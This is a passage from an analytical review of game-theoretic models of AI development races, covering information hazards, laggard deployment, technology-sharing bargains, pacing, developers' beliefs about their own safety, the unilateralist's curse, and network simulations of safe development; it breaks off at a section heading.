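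Lower decisiveness usually makes the race safer, because a state gains less by cutting corners. It can also change whether full or private information is riskier. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, for example, full information is riskier when m is above 6, and private information is riskier below that. States that can see each other's capability take their greatest risks when they are nearly level, and a little luck in the outcome quickly makes those risks less rewarding. States that know only their own capability cut back more slowly as luck matters more, because a weak state doesn't know how far behind it is and keeps taking risks. Having no information is never worse than having private information.

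The information hazard therefore depends on how predictable research is. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to measure, but suggest that it rises as a project nears completion, citing the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the race had become faster and more secretive.

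Emery-Xu and colleagues' example of private information is less convincing. In the late 1950s, the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and began a rapid build-up, which they attribute to American ignorance of Soviet capability. But by 1961 the United States had learned that it was ahead, with 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. It still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after that ignorance had ended.

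Emery-Xu and colleagues relax a second assumption, that only the winner's precautions matter. With full information, the runner-up in the original model chooses a safety level of (1 − e)Δ/e when the gap is smaller than e. This level is zero at e = 1. The runner-up's recklessness does no direct harm because its AI never runs, but it stops the leader from being more careful. If losers can also cause disasters, for instance while testing their systems, the risk goes up because losers tend to be the weaker and less careful states, and because every state has less reason to take precautions when its safety depends only partly on them. If the winner's and loser's precautions matter equally and e = 1, states without any information take half the precautions they otherwise would.

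### A laggard that can deploy

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, goes further by letting a state that is behind deploy its technology before the leader has won. Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. In each period, a state either waits, in which case it may learn more, or deploys a version of the technology no more capable than its knowledge allows. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

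Below level 3, safety depends on how well a state understands what it is deploying. A state that deploys at the limit of its knowledge causes a disaster with probability δ₀. If it deploys a version one level below that limit, the probability is only δ₁. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 in a disaster. These are the payoffs used by Armstrong and colleagues, each reduced by 1.

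If a state is at level 1 and its rival is at level 2, any version the state deploys is at its limit and carries the higher risk, δ₀. If it catches up before deploying, it can deploy an equally capable version at the lower risk, δ₁. Catching up makes the laggard a safer competitor, but also gives it more reason to deploy.

Which effect is stronger depends on enmity and on q, the probability that a level-1 version settles the race by victory or disaster. Suppose two states at level 2 both plan to wait for mastery. Each expects to lose half the time, for a payoff of −e/2. Deploying the cautious version early gains a state e/2 whenever the attempt settles the race, but causes a disaster with probability δ₁. If eq is at most 2δ₁, the attempt isn't worth the risk, so no state deploys until the technology is safe. Somewhat above that value, tied states deploy the cautious version while a laggard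 still waits, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. At higher values, the laggard deploys its riskier version instead of conceding, which makes a gap more dangerous. The leader may then take more risk too, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

A laggard is most dangerous when it is desperate to avoid losing and just capable enough to have a chance. A laggard with almost no chance gives up, and overall risk is then often at its lowest. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern when a disaster harms mainly the state that caused it, and when there are more than two racers. With two leaders and one laggard, the race can be safer than a three-way tie or a race with a single leader.

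In this model, making the technology safer can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one worked example, enmity is 0.3 and the cautious version has a 5% risk. If the risk of deploying at the limit is below about 17%, both states deploy at the limit at every stage. Between 17% and 20%, a laggard waits. Above 20%, the leader waits as well, and the two deploy the cautious version if they draw level. Safety research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy at the limit at every stage, increasing the overall chance of disaster. Once both states deploy at the limit, further safety improvements lower that chance again.

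These results describe the best case, because when the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the least risk. They prove the pattern of gaps and ties only for certain ranges of the risks and of the speed of learning, although their calculations suggest that it holds more widely. They discuss whether other countries should help a laggard catch up or help a leader extend its lead, and think that reducing enmity may be better than either.

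### Trading technology for restraint

In the models discussed so far, the racers cannot make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a preliminary draft, studies a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard stops its own research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power while checking that they are not building weapons.

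In each period of the model, two states choose whether to do research. Discoveries bring immediate benefits, and each has a small chance of leading to a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains and the loser suffers in every later period. Research also occasionally causes failures that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader gives it one older discovery for each new one the leader makes, which keeps the gap constant. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

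The laggard accepts the bargain only if the gap is wide enough, since with a narrow gap it has a good chance of winning. The leader shares its discoveries only if the gap is narrow enough, since with a wide gap it has little to fear from a race. In one example, a gap of one discovery is too small for the laggard and a gap of three is too large for the leader, so the bargain works only at two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable and the breakthrough matters a great deal. A wide gap is enough to prevent a race when ordinary discoveries have little value, but no gap prevents one when they are too valuable.

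Higher stakes make the bargain easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing in their example from 4 to 1, no capability gap leads to a bargain. The laggard would accept however far behind it was, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a greater dislike of losing never makes the race safer.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology succeeds. A laggard that takes money falls further behind, and once it is no longer a threat, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. A sharing deal can also hold when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research, or when the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, though for different values of the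 model's parameters.

The historical model for the bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. Several of the countries that demanded this help could have built a bomb within about a decade, which fits the idea that a laggard needs a credible threat. But Stafford and Trager also report studies finding that countries with civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue weapons. Technology given in return for restraint may therefore narrow the gap that the bargain depends on.

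### Leaders that slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader may let its rival catch up without transferring any technology. The danger depends only on how far the more advanced of the two firms is ahead of safety. In the paper's "pacing strategy", the follower always races. The leader may race for a while, then pauses or slows until the follower catches up, and the two then advance together at the speed of safety progress. A leader that starts too far ahead of safety keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting.

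Whether pacing can last depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens two racing firms. Suppose a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's, and safety advances at a fraction g of the maximum speed. Racing together instead of pacing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's profit growth. If the hazard is lower than this, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. If the rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α, because it also falls behind. If the hazard exceeds this loss, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two values, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

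In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is exactly level with safety and has a small lead. Racing is worth 0.345 to it, in units of its current profit. Slowing down until the follower catches up is worth 0.340 if the follower then keeps racing and 0.370 if it paces. The gap is the same in both cases, so the leader's choice depends on how it expects the follower to behave after catching up.

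Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Suppose that a firm's internal progress becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a delay L, where one unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces can build a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival finds out, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then starts to race. Pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is below the lower threshold, and can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the two thresholds, it survives only if the delay is short enough. With a constant hazard and the example's other values, the longest tolerable delay is 0.04 at a hazard of 0.55, 0.20 at 0.7 and 0.61 at 0.9. The paper suggests placing outside evaluators within firms to shorten the delay.

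Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that cannot restart once they stop in a companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they race only up to a limit, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will stop too. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster. But when a firm is moderately confident that its rival is rational, faster detection can at first encourage it to wait for the rival to stop before stopping itself.

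### Why the models disagree about gaps

The models differ first in whether a loser can do harm. Armstrong and colleagues assume that it cannot and that the leader always wins, so a wide gap only gives the leader more room for precautions. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard can also deploy, and a larger gap does not by itself reduce its chance of success with a given version. With enmity at 0.9 and a gap of 0.9, there is no risk in the first model. In the second, a race with a clear leader can be among the most dangerous if the laggard has a version powerful enough to gamble on.

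The two models also differ in where safety comes from. In the first, even a weak team can choose complete safety, and a more capable team is safer only because it can give up some of its score and still compete. In the second, more knowledge makes a given system safer. A trailing team that catches up therefore has a better way to compete than taking risks, so the race can be safer when teams are tied than when one is ahead.

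The remaining differences come from whether developers choose once or can respond to each other. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses once, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to cut corners. When firms can respond, the same knowledge lets each punish a rival that speeds up, which is why transparency supports pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A capability gap also changes what each side can threaten. A laggard with no chance of winning is harmless in a race that happens once, but in the technology-sharing model it may be too weak to hold the leader to a bargain.

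In an actual race, the most useful thing to find out is whether the second-place developer could deploy a dangerous system before anyone has won. If it could not, the case for wide gaps is strong. If it could, much depends on how badly it wants to avoid losing and on whether people who fall behind take more risks, which researchers can test in experiments. The disagreement largely disappears at moderate enmity, because the laggard in both models prefers to let a safe leader win.

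## The case that aims and beliefs decide the outcome

Enmity strongly affects the outcome in the capability models, but each model assigns every developer the same level of it. Actual developers may differ in how badly they want to avoid losing, and they disagree about whose systems are safe and how likely a disaster is. If these differences matter, two races with the same capability gap can end differently depending on which developers are competing. The mathematics supports this, although the second-place developer's aims often matter most.

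### When only one side hates losing

Armstrong and colleagues list unequal enmity as a possible refinement of their model but do not develop it. The extension below is a new calculation based on their payoffs for two teams that know each other's capability.

Let e₁ be the leader's enmity and e₂ the runner-up's. As in the original model, the runner-up stays behind only if the leader's safety is at most the gap Δ divided by enmity, which here is the runner-up's enmity, e₂. The leader therefore settles at a safety level of Δ/e₂, or 1 if Δ exceeds e₂, whatever its own enmity. When both teams choose at once, even a leader with no enmity never wants to let its rival win, because it prefers the safer winner and can win with Δ more safety than the runner-up picks.

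With a gap of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Leader's enmity | Runner-up's enmity | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

A tolerant leader facing a hostile runner-up is no safer than a hostile leader would be in the same position. But a hostile leader facing a tolerant runner-up takes every precaution, because nobody is threatening to undercut it.

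Replacing the two teams with a pair of average ones, each with enmity 0.5, misestimates the risk in any single race, whichever team is ahead, though the errors nearly cancel over many races. If capabilities are random and μ = 2, the risk is 38% when the team with enmity 0.9 trails and 5% when the team with enmity 0.1 trails. Each happens half the time, so the overall risk is about 22%, compared with 23% for the average pair. The error in a single race matters because the race to build advanced AI may happen only once.

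With three or more teams, the team that limits the leader's safety may not be the runner-up. Suppose the second team is 0.2 behind the leader with enmity 0.25, and the third is 0.4 behind with enmity 1. The second team would tolerate a leader with safety up to 0.8, but the third would undercut any leader with safety above 0.4, so the leader chooses 0.4.

A leader who wants more room for precautions should therefore try to make its rivals mind its victory less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines one way to do this, where firms pledge a share τ of an extremely large prize to good causes. If firms consider such a gift w times as bad as a disaster, the pledge multiplies their enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τw). With enmity e = 1, a gap of 0.3, a pledge of half the prize and w = 0.2, enmity falls to 0.56 and the leader's safety, by the paper's formula, is 0.54 instead of 0.3.

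The pledge in that proposal binds only if every competitor signs, but in the unequal-enmity calculation a pledge by the leader alone achieves most of the effect, because it reduces what the runner-up stands to lose. The runner-up's enmity falls to 0.6 and the leader's safety rises to 0.5. The leader keeps half the prize and values the half it gives away at 80% of its worth, so its expected payoff also rises, from 0.3 to 0.45.

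### A leader that can commit

The leader's tolerance starts to matter if the leader can choose first and cannot change its choice. Suppose it publicly commits to full safety. If the gap is smaller than e₂, the runner-up then overtakes, but it has no reason to take more risk than it needs to, so it wins with safety just below 1 − Δ.

When the gap is 0.2 and the runner-up has enmity 0.9, the probability of disaster is 20% if the leader concedes and 78% if it holds on. The leader's choice depends on its own enmity, e₁. It gets 0.8(1 − e₁) from conceding and 0.22 from holding on, so it concedes if e₁ is below about 0.72. A leader with enmity 0.1 gets 0.72 by conceding, more than three times what it would get by holding on. A leader with enmity 0.9 would get only 0.08 by conceding, so it holds on.

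Conceding lowers the risk only in close races, where the gap is less than e₂/(1 + e₂), which is 0.47 in this example. If the gap is wider, the leader could have won with more safety than the runner-up would use.

The commitment also has to be irreversible. Otherwise, once the runner-up has settled at 0.8, the leader could retake first place by slightly reducing its own safety, and the runner-up would respond by cutting its safety again. They would keep cutting until the leader was back at 0.22. A promise to put safety first that the leader could break therefore gives the runner-up no reason to compete less hard.

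A further difficulty is that conceding hands the technology to the more hostile side. Enmity, which the formula reduces to e₁, may reflect a well-founded fear of what a rival would do with its success, and a leader with that fear will not concede at any realistic gap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable to them.

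### Trust in one's own precautions

A developer that values a rival's safe success as much as its own may still race if it thinks the rival is careless. A forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, combines these two motives in one condition. Let α be the value the developer places on the rival's safe success as a fraction of the value it places on its own (1 − e in the terms used above), and let β be the rival's chance of a safe outcome as a fraction of the developer's. The developer should move resources from safety to capability only if the proportional loss of safety, divided by the proportional gain in its chance of winning, is less than 1 − αβ.

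If α is 0.5 and the two developers are equally safe, the limit is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 if the rival is half as safe and falls to zero if the rival is twice as safe, in which case the developer should never cut corners. A completely tolerant developer facing a rival half as safe would behave the same as a moderately hostile developer facing an equally safe rival, because both have a limit of 0.5.

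Tan builds the belief into his deployment game and calls the result the Saviour's Trap. With the winner taking the whole prize, a developer's gain from leading instead of following is

π(self)V − I + D(π(self) − π(rival)),

where π(self) and π(rival) are the chances of a safe outcome that the developer assigns to its own system and to its rival's. The catastrophe term, which cancels when the two chances are equal, now returns multiplied by the difference between them. He calls that third term the saviour premium.

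Let V = 100 and I = 10.

| Belief about own and rival's safety | Gain from leading, D = 1,000 | Gain from leading, D = 10,000 | V above which leading beats following, D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 150 | 1,050 | Any, even zero |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 50 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | −60 | −960 | 220 |

Self-trust triples the gain at D = 1,000, and the developer would want to deploy first even if the prize were worthless. Tan's conclusion that the most worried players have the strongest incentive to race holds only for those who trust themselves more than their rivals. The same formula gives the opposite result in the bottom row, where a worried player who thinks its rival is safer has the strongest incentive to hold back. Greater harm from a catastrophe magnifies the effect of whichever belief a developer already has. A developer that gives itself 0.6 holds back at D = 1,000 once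 it rates its rival more than 5 percentage points safer, and at D = 10,000 half a point is enough.

Agreement between the developers about how safe each one is matters most. Suppose both believe that developer A's chance of a safe outcome is 0.6 and B's is 0.5. At V = 100, B would rather follow than lead. A knows this, so it can judge deployment on its own merits, and it holds back because deploying would give it an expected payoff of −350. Neither deploys until V reaches 220, when B begins to prefer leading. If they agreed that both had a 0.6 chance, each would want to pre-empt the other once V reached 16.7. If each gave itself 0.6 and the other 0.5, both would want to do so from the start. The race therefore eases when both developers recognise a real difference in safety, but intensifies when each wrongly believes it is the safer one.

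### When self-trust is warranted

Tan quotes the heads of three AI companies who have justified their own acceleration in roughly this way. At most one of the three companies can be the safest, but some of the others may still be right to race, because a developer only has to be safer than whoever would deploy in its place. However, when two developers each claim to be safer than the other, at least one is mistaken, and the mistake harms both.

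It is also easy to put the wrong value for π(self) into the formula. Because the formula is meant to justify rushing, π(self) has to be the safety of the system the developer would deploy in a rush. Suppose a developer would reach 0.6 if it took its time, and its rival is at 0.5. If rushing lowers the developer's own chance to 0.5, the saviour premium disappears and the gain is 40. If rushing lowers it to 0.45, the gain is −15, and the developer should let its rival go first.

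Still, a careful developer can sometimes make the world safer by taking more risk. In the forum post's model, a rival is likely both to win and to cause a disaster. The careful developer starts with probability p of winning and probability q of a safe outcome if it wins. By moving resources to capability, it can raise its chance of winning linearly to one half, at which point its system is as unsafe as the rival's. A commenter corrected an error in the post's first answer, and the writer accepted the correction. The corrected answer is that a developer that cares only about avoiding disaster should cut its own safety if p is below 25%.

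For instance, suppose the careful developer has a 10% chance of winning and an 80% chance of being safe if it wins, while the rival has a 20% chance of being safe if it wins. The overall chance of a safe outcome is then 26%. The careful developer can raise this to about 29% at most, by speeding up until its chance of winning is 25% and its own chance of being safe has fallen to 57.5%. That is a small gain for giving up 22.5 points of its own safety, and the calculation assumes that the rival does not speed up in response.

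A developer should therefore base its trust in itself partly on something it can check. Tan treats the beliefs as given, but suggests that unequal investment in safety research could produce a real difference, which outsiders could in principle verify. Without such a check, a developer may think its rival careless only because it knows far more about its own precautions than about its rival's. Mistakes about capability have a similar effect. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that an actor who overestimates a rival's progress may invest too much in capability and so raise the risk.

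### The most optimistic developer

Even developers who share the same aims and have no special faith in themselves can estimate the danger differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, surveys of AI researchers report median probabilities of catastrophe of 5 to 10 per cent, a group of professional forecasters gives 25 per cent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the AI Futures Project gives 75 per cent for development at full speed. These numbers do not all describe the same event, but the differences are large enough to affect conduct. In the Careful/Fast game with D = 20, going Fast against a Careful rival is the better choice if the probability of disaster is below one in six, which is true of the survey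 medians but not of the other two estimates.

Beliefs about risk also affect how much anyone would give up for a common rule. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if full speed carries a 75% risk, and by 21 points if the risk is 25%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model several well-meaning agents, any one of whom can act alone. Each wants to act only if the action would be good for everyone. None knows the action's true value, V*, so each estimates it as V* plus a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If p is the probability that one agent wrongly estimates a positive value, the probability that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

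Suppose that deploying a system is worth −1 and that the errors in developers' estimates of that value are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer goes ahead with probability 16%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 29% with two developers, about 50% with four, and 58% with five. Nobody is selfish, and the estimates are right on average, but whether the system is deployed depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of five is usually too high.

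One of the paper's historical examples is a weapons race. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could set off a chain reaction and at first told no one. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, triggered the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

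Tan describes his Saviour's Trap as a version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanisms differ. In the curse, the value of acting is the same whoever acts, and adding agents increases the danger by adding chances for error. In the trap, each developer thinks the value depends on who acts, and two developers are enough to create the danger. The curse and the trap can also reinforce each other. In the curse alone, a pessimist watches while an optimist goes ahead, but in a race, a pessimist who expects an optimist to deploy has a reason to deploy first.

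The curse can also work against restraint. Bostrom and colleagues include cases in which any one agent can spoil a plan that needs everyone. If a joint pause would be worth +1 and five developers judge it with the same errors as before, the chance that at least one refuses to join is again 58%.

### What correlated errors change

The 58% figure assumes independent errors, which is doubtful for AI developers. They read the same papers, hire from the same places and use many of the same tests. The table shows the effect of correlation between five developers' errors, with everything else unchanged. The last column gives the probability that the average of their estimates is positive, which is how often they would go ahead if they pooled their judgements. (The figures for correlated errors and for pooling are calculations made here.)

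| Correlation between errors | At least one goes ahead | The average estimate is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 10% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse, because five developers who think alike have fewer than five independent chances to make a mistake. Correlation also makes pooling less useful, because pooling cannot remove an error that everyone shares. Pooling can almost eliminate the danger when errors are independent, but it doesn't help when they are perfectly correlated.

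A consistent bias is worse than either. In discussing who should have a vote, Bostrom and colleagues mention that some agents can't act only because they thought the action was a bad idea and never developed the means. Likewise, people who consider advanced AI too dangerous to build may not found companies to build it, so those who do would tend to be optimists. If every estimate were too high by 1, each developer would go ahead half the time, at least one of five would do so 97% of the time, and the average of their estimates would be positive half the time. Polling the developers would then do little good, and outsiders' opinions would be worth more.

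### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. Developers could share their evidence, although they often still disagree afterward. They could hold a majority vote, which in the example with five independent developers cuts the probability of going ahead from 58% to 3%. Or each could allow for the curse privately, by working out what the value would be if its own estimate were the highest. When true values and errors vary equally, an agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. With four developers and a true value of −1, the higher threshold reduces the chance of deployment from 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, at least one developer still goes ahead 94% of the time, so the higher threshold rarely prevents a beneficial deployment.

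In the race models, though, a developer that sets a stricter standard for going ahead loses ground to one that does not. The remedies work if everyone adopts them, as biologists did in 1974 when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. National laws may only move the problem to the most optimistic country, which will be the most likely to allow the work.

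Some critics think the curse deserves less worry. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, cites the original paper's concession that the historical record does not clearly favour making dissidents conform. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies had so many other restraints on independent action that the curse may have usefully offset them.

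Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often solve the problem. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme risks, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI fits all three. That exception seems right as long as nobody outside a developer can stop a deployment. If a regulator could stop it, one optimistic developer would no longer be enough for the deployment to go ahead.

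### Sincere aims and unchanged conduct

A sceptic can grant that developers sincerely hold different aims and still deny that those aims much affect what they do. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin their paper with this exchange and show how two firms that sincerely support a joint pause could still race until disaster.

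Each firm in their model would rather stop if the other stops, but is unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. If trust in the rival's rationality is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster with certainty. If trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. The firms' preferences are the same in all three cases, and only their beliefs about each other change.

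This is a good reply to the view that kind intentions are enough. It fits the tolerant leader who cannot commit, the fearful developer with a reckless rival, and the players in Tan's original model, for whom the size of the catastrophe cancels out. It is much weaker as an argument that aims never matter. A more tolerant runner-up directly allows the leader to be safer, and a leader that can commit acts on its own enmity. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that purely selfish firms can sometimes hold back together, but notes that they would do so more easily if they also counted society's losses.

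Aims and beliefs are hard to observe, however. A developer may race because it is indifferent to disaster, hostile to its rival, proud of its own precautions or convinced that others will not stop, and its conduct in a close race could be the same in every case. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tried to separate two explanations for unsafe choices, people's own attitudes to risk and their position in the race. Outside a laboratory, the best evidence would come from times when competitive pressure eases, such as when a developer has a wide lead or its rivals have verifiably slowed down. A developer that had raced only because it felt forced to would then slow down too.

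## The case that unequal influence makes races safer

Two developers with the same abilities, aims and beliefs can still differ in how many rivals they compete with and how many others copy them. Cimpeanu, Santos, Pereira, Lenaerts and Han study this inequality in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. They place the players of Han and colleagues' race game on a network and simulate how safe and unsafe development spread. They conclude that when a few players have far more connections than the rest, safe development often survives in conditions where it would die out if all players were equally connected. A regulator might then need to control only the few highly connected players.

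### Placing developers on a network

In the original game, any player can meet any other. In the network version, players compete with and copy only their neighbours, the players they are linked to. The paper compares three kinds of network.

- In a complete graph, every player has a link to every other. This is the original game, with 100 players.
- In a square lattice, 1,024 players form a grid and each has four neighbours.
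- In a scale-free network, most of the 1,000 players have very few links and a few players, called hubs, have a great many.

The scale-free networks grow one player at a time. Each newcomer links to two existing players and is more likely to pick those that already have many links. The average player has four links, but by the standard formula for such networks, about half have only two and about 14 in 1,000 have 20 or more. The most connected player usually has around 60. In a second version, each newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the players at both ends. This produces high clustering, meaning that a player's neighbours are often linked to each other.

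Each player starts with a randomly assigned strategy, either always safe or always unsafe. In each generation, players run a separate race against each neighbour and add up their payoffs. A player then looks at one random neighbour and may copy its strategy, following the same rule as in the original game. The paper sets β, which controls how strongly players respond to differences in payoff, at 1. In short races, this makes copying a neighbour with a higher payoff nearly automatic. Two safe players get about 50 each from one race, and a difference of only 5 makes a player 99% likely to copy the neighbour who has more.

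### Short races and long races

In a short race between players with equal influence, where unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, unsafe development takes over when the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%, even though everyone would be better off if all players developed safely. Putting the players on a lattice, where each interacts only with its neighbours, changes very little. Some players develop safely when the risk is just below 78%, and giving each player eight neighbours instead of four makes almost no difference.

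Scale-free networks make a much larger difference, allowing safe development to survive over a far wider range of risks. Clustering widens that range further. The benefit is greatest near the top of the danger zone, at risks such as 65%, but there is none near the bottom, so the paper still recommends regulation for short races.

The results for long races are more mixed. Developers in these races depend on market income, and an unsafe developer may be found out and earn nothing that round. If this happens 60% of the time, safe play spreads through a fully connected population at any level of risk, even though the players would earn more by all being unsafe when the risk is below 22%. On a scale-free network, more of them stay unsafe, which raises their earnings when the risk is low. But some unsafe play also persists above 22%, where safety would be better for everyone. The paper acknowledges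 this drawback but describes such cases as rare. Clustering, which helps in short races, also strengthens the network's effect in long ones.

Across all the conditions simulated, scale-free networks reduce unsafe play in most.

### Why hubs matter

A hub earns more than its neighbours mainly because it takes part in more races. In the short race with a 50% risk, two safe players earn 1 each, two unsafe players earn 0.75 each, and an unsafe player earns 1.5 against a safe one. A safe hub with 60 links, half of them to safe players, earns 30. An unsafe neighbour with four links, all to safe players, earns only 6, so it copies the hub even though its own strategy does better in each race.

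Neighbours copy an unsafe hub for the same reason. But once each hub's neighbours have copied it, the safe hub earns 60 and an unsafe hub of the same size earns 45. If the two hubs are linked, the unsafe one will copy the safe one. The competition is now between groups whose members all behave the same way, and the safe group wins at any risk above 33%, which is also the level above which joint safety is better for everyone.

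The number of links each hub has also matters. At a 40% risk, an unsafe group earns 0.9 per link and a safe group earns 1, so an unsafe hub beats a safe one if it has at least about 11% more links. At a 65% risk, it would need nearly twice as many. This fits the finding that networks help most when the risk is high. It could also explain why some unsafe play persists in long races. In those races, at a 30% risk, unsafe groups earn 0.9 per link and safe groups earn 1, so an unsafe hub with somewhat more links can keep playing unsafe.

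### Converting the best-connected players

The paper next turns some players into a committed minority, called zealots, who always act safely even when this lowers their payoff. The simulations convert players in order of their number of links, starting with the largest hub, until the top 10% are zealots.

In a short race with a 50% risk, making the hubs permanently safe sharply increases safety across the whole population. Converting the next best-connected players adds less, and the effect soon levels off. Converting the same 10% of players in reverse order, with the largest hubs last, removes the early surge. In a fully connected population, where nobody is a hub, making 10% of the players permanently safe hardly affects the others.

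When the risk is only 10%, the players are better off developing unsafely, and converting hubs reduces unsafe development much more gradually because most of the other players carry on as before. The paper presents this as an advantage for a regulator that doesn't know the risk, because controlling the hubs would help a lot if the risk is high and do little harm if it is low.

However, converting too few hubs does not work in a short race. One test made only a tenth of the hubs permanently safe, probably one or two players, and added 10 million to their payoffs so that their neighbours would always copy them. Safety improved only slightly.

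In a long race, converting the single largest hub, 0.1% of the population, is usually enough to make everyone safe. The earnings per round below, which assume unsafe developers have a 60% chance of exposure, help explain why.

| Own choice and rival's choice | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe against safe | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Safe against unsafe | 2.04 | 2.04 |
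| Unsafe against unsafe | 1.15 | 0.90 |

Safe play earns more whatever the rival does, because a safe developer takes the whole market whenever its rival is exposed. A safe hub, meaning a developer with many links, earns about twice as much per link among unsafe neighbours as they earn from each other. A hub that is free to switch might still copy an unsafe developer before safety spreads, but a hub converted to safety cannot switch back, so it can start the spread of safe play that the payoffs already favour.

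That makes the result less remarkable than it sounds. All the published runs of the long-race experiment use a 60% chance of exposure, so they don't show that one hub would be enough under weak monitoring.

The hub promotes safety just as effectively when safety leaves the players worse off. At a 10% risk, two safe developers earn 1 each instead of 1.15, so converting the hub lowers their income by about 13%. The paper treats this as a loss of useful innovation and suggests that players who adjust to their rivals might prevent it. But as in the original game, that judgement leaves out any harm to the public.

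### When more links do not mean more income

The advantage of hubs nearly disappears if the simulation divides each player's payoff by its number of links. Scale-free networks then give much the same results as populations of equals, and in some long races they produce more unsafe play. In the short-race example, a safe hub with 60 safe neighbours averages 1 per link, while an unsafe player surrounded by safe ones averages 1.5, so the hub no longer looks like the better player to copy.

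The benefit can disappear even when payoffs aren't divided. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda simulated 5,000 players in a prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators earn 1 each and every player is charged a fee for each link. A scale-free network greatly increases cooperation while the fee is below 0.24. At a fee of 0.3, it helps only if the temptation to defect is modest, and at a fee of 1 it doesn't help at all. Well-connected players then earn less than the others, who stop copying them. The fee makes no difference where everyone has the same number of links.

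Whether this argument applies to AI depends largely on whether a developer gets richer by competing with more rivals. A developer that sells in many markets may. But the race game includes only private risk, so an extra race seldom hurts a developer. If each race also carried an expected loss from a shared catastrophe, that loss would act like Masuda's fee, and hubs could lose their influence.

The paper also suggests making the network of developers more unequal as a way out of the race. However, *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes* (Pinheiro and Hartmann, 2017) simulates the prisoner's dilemma and suggests that cooperation in large networks needs some inequality to do well, but does best with a moderate amount.

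### Whether people copy the successful

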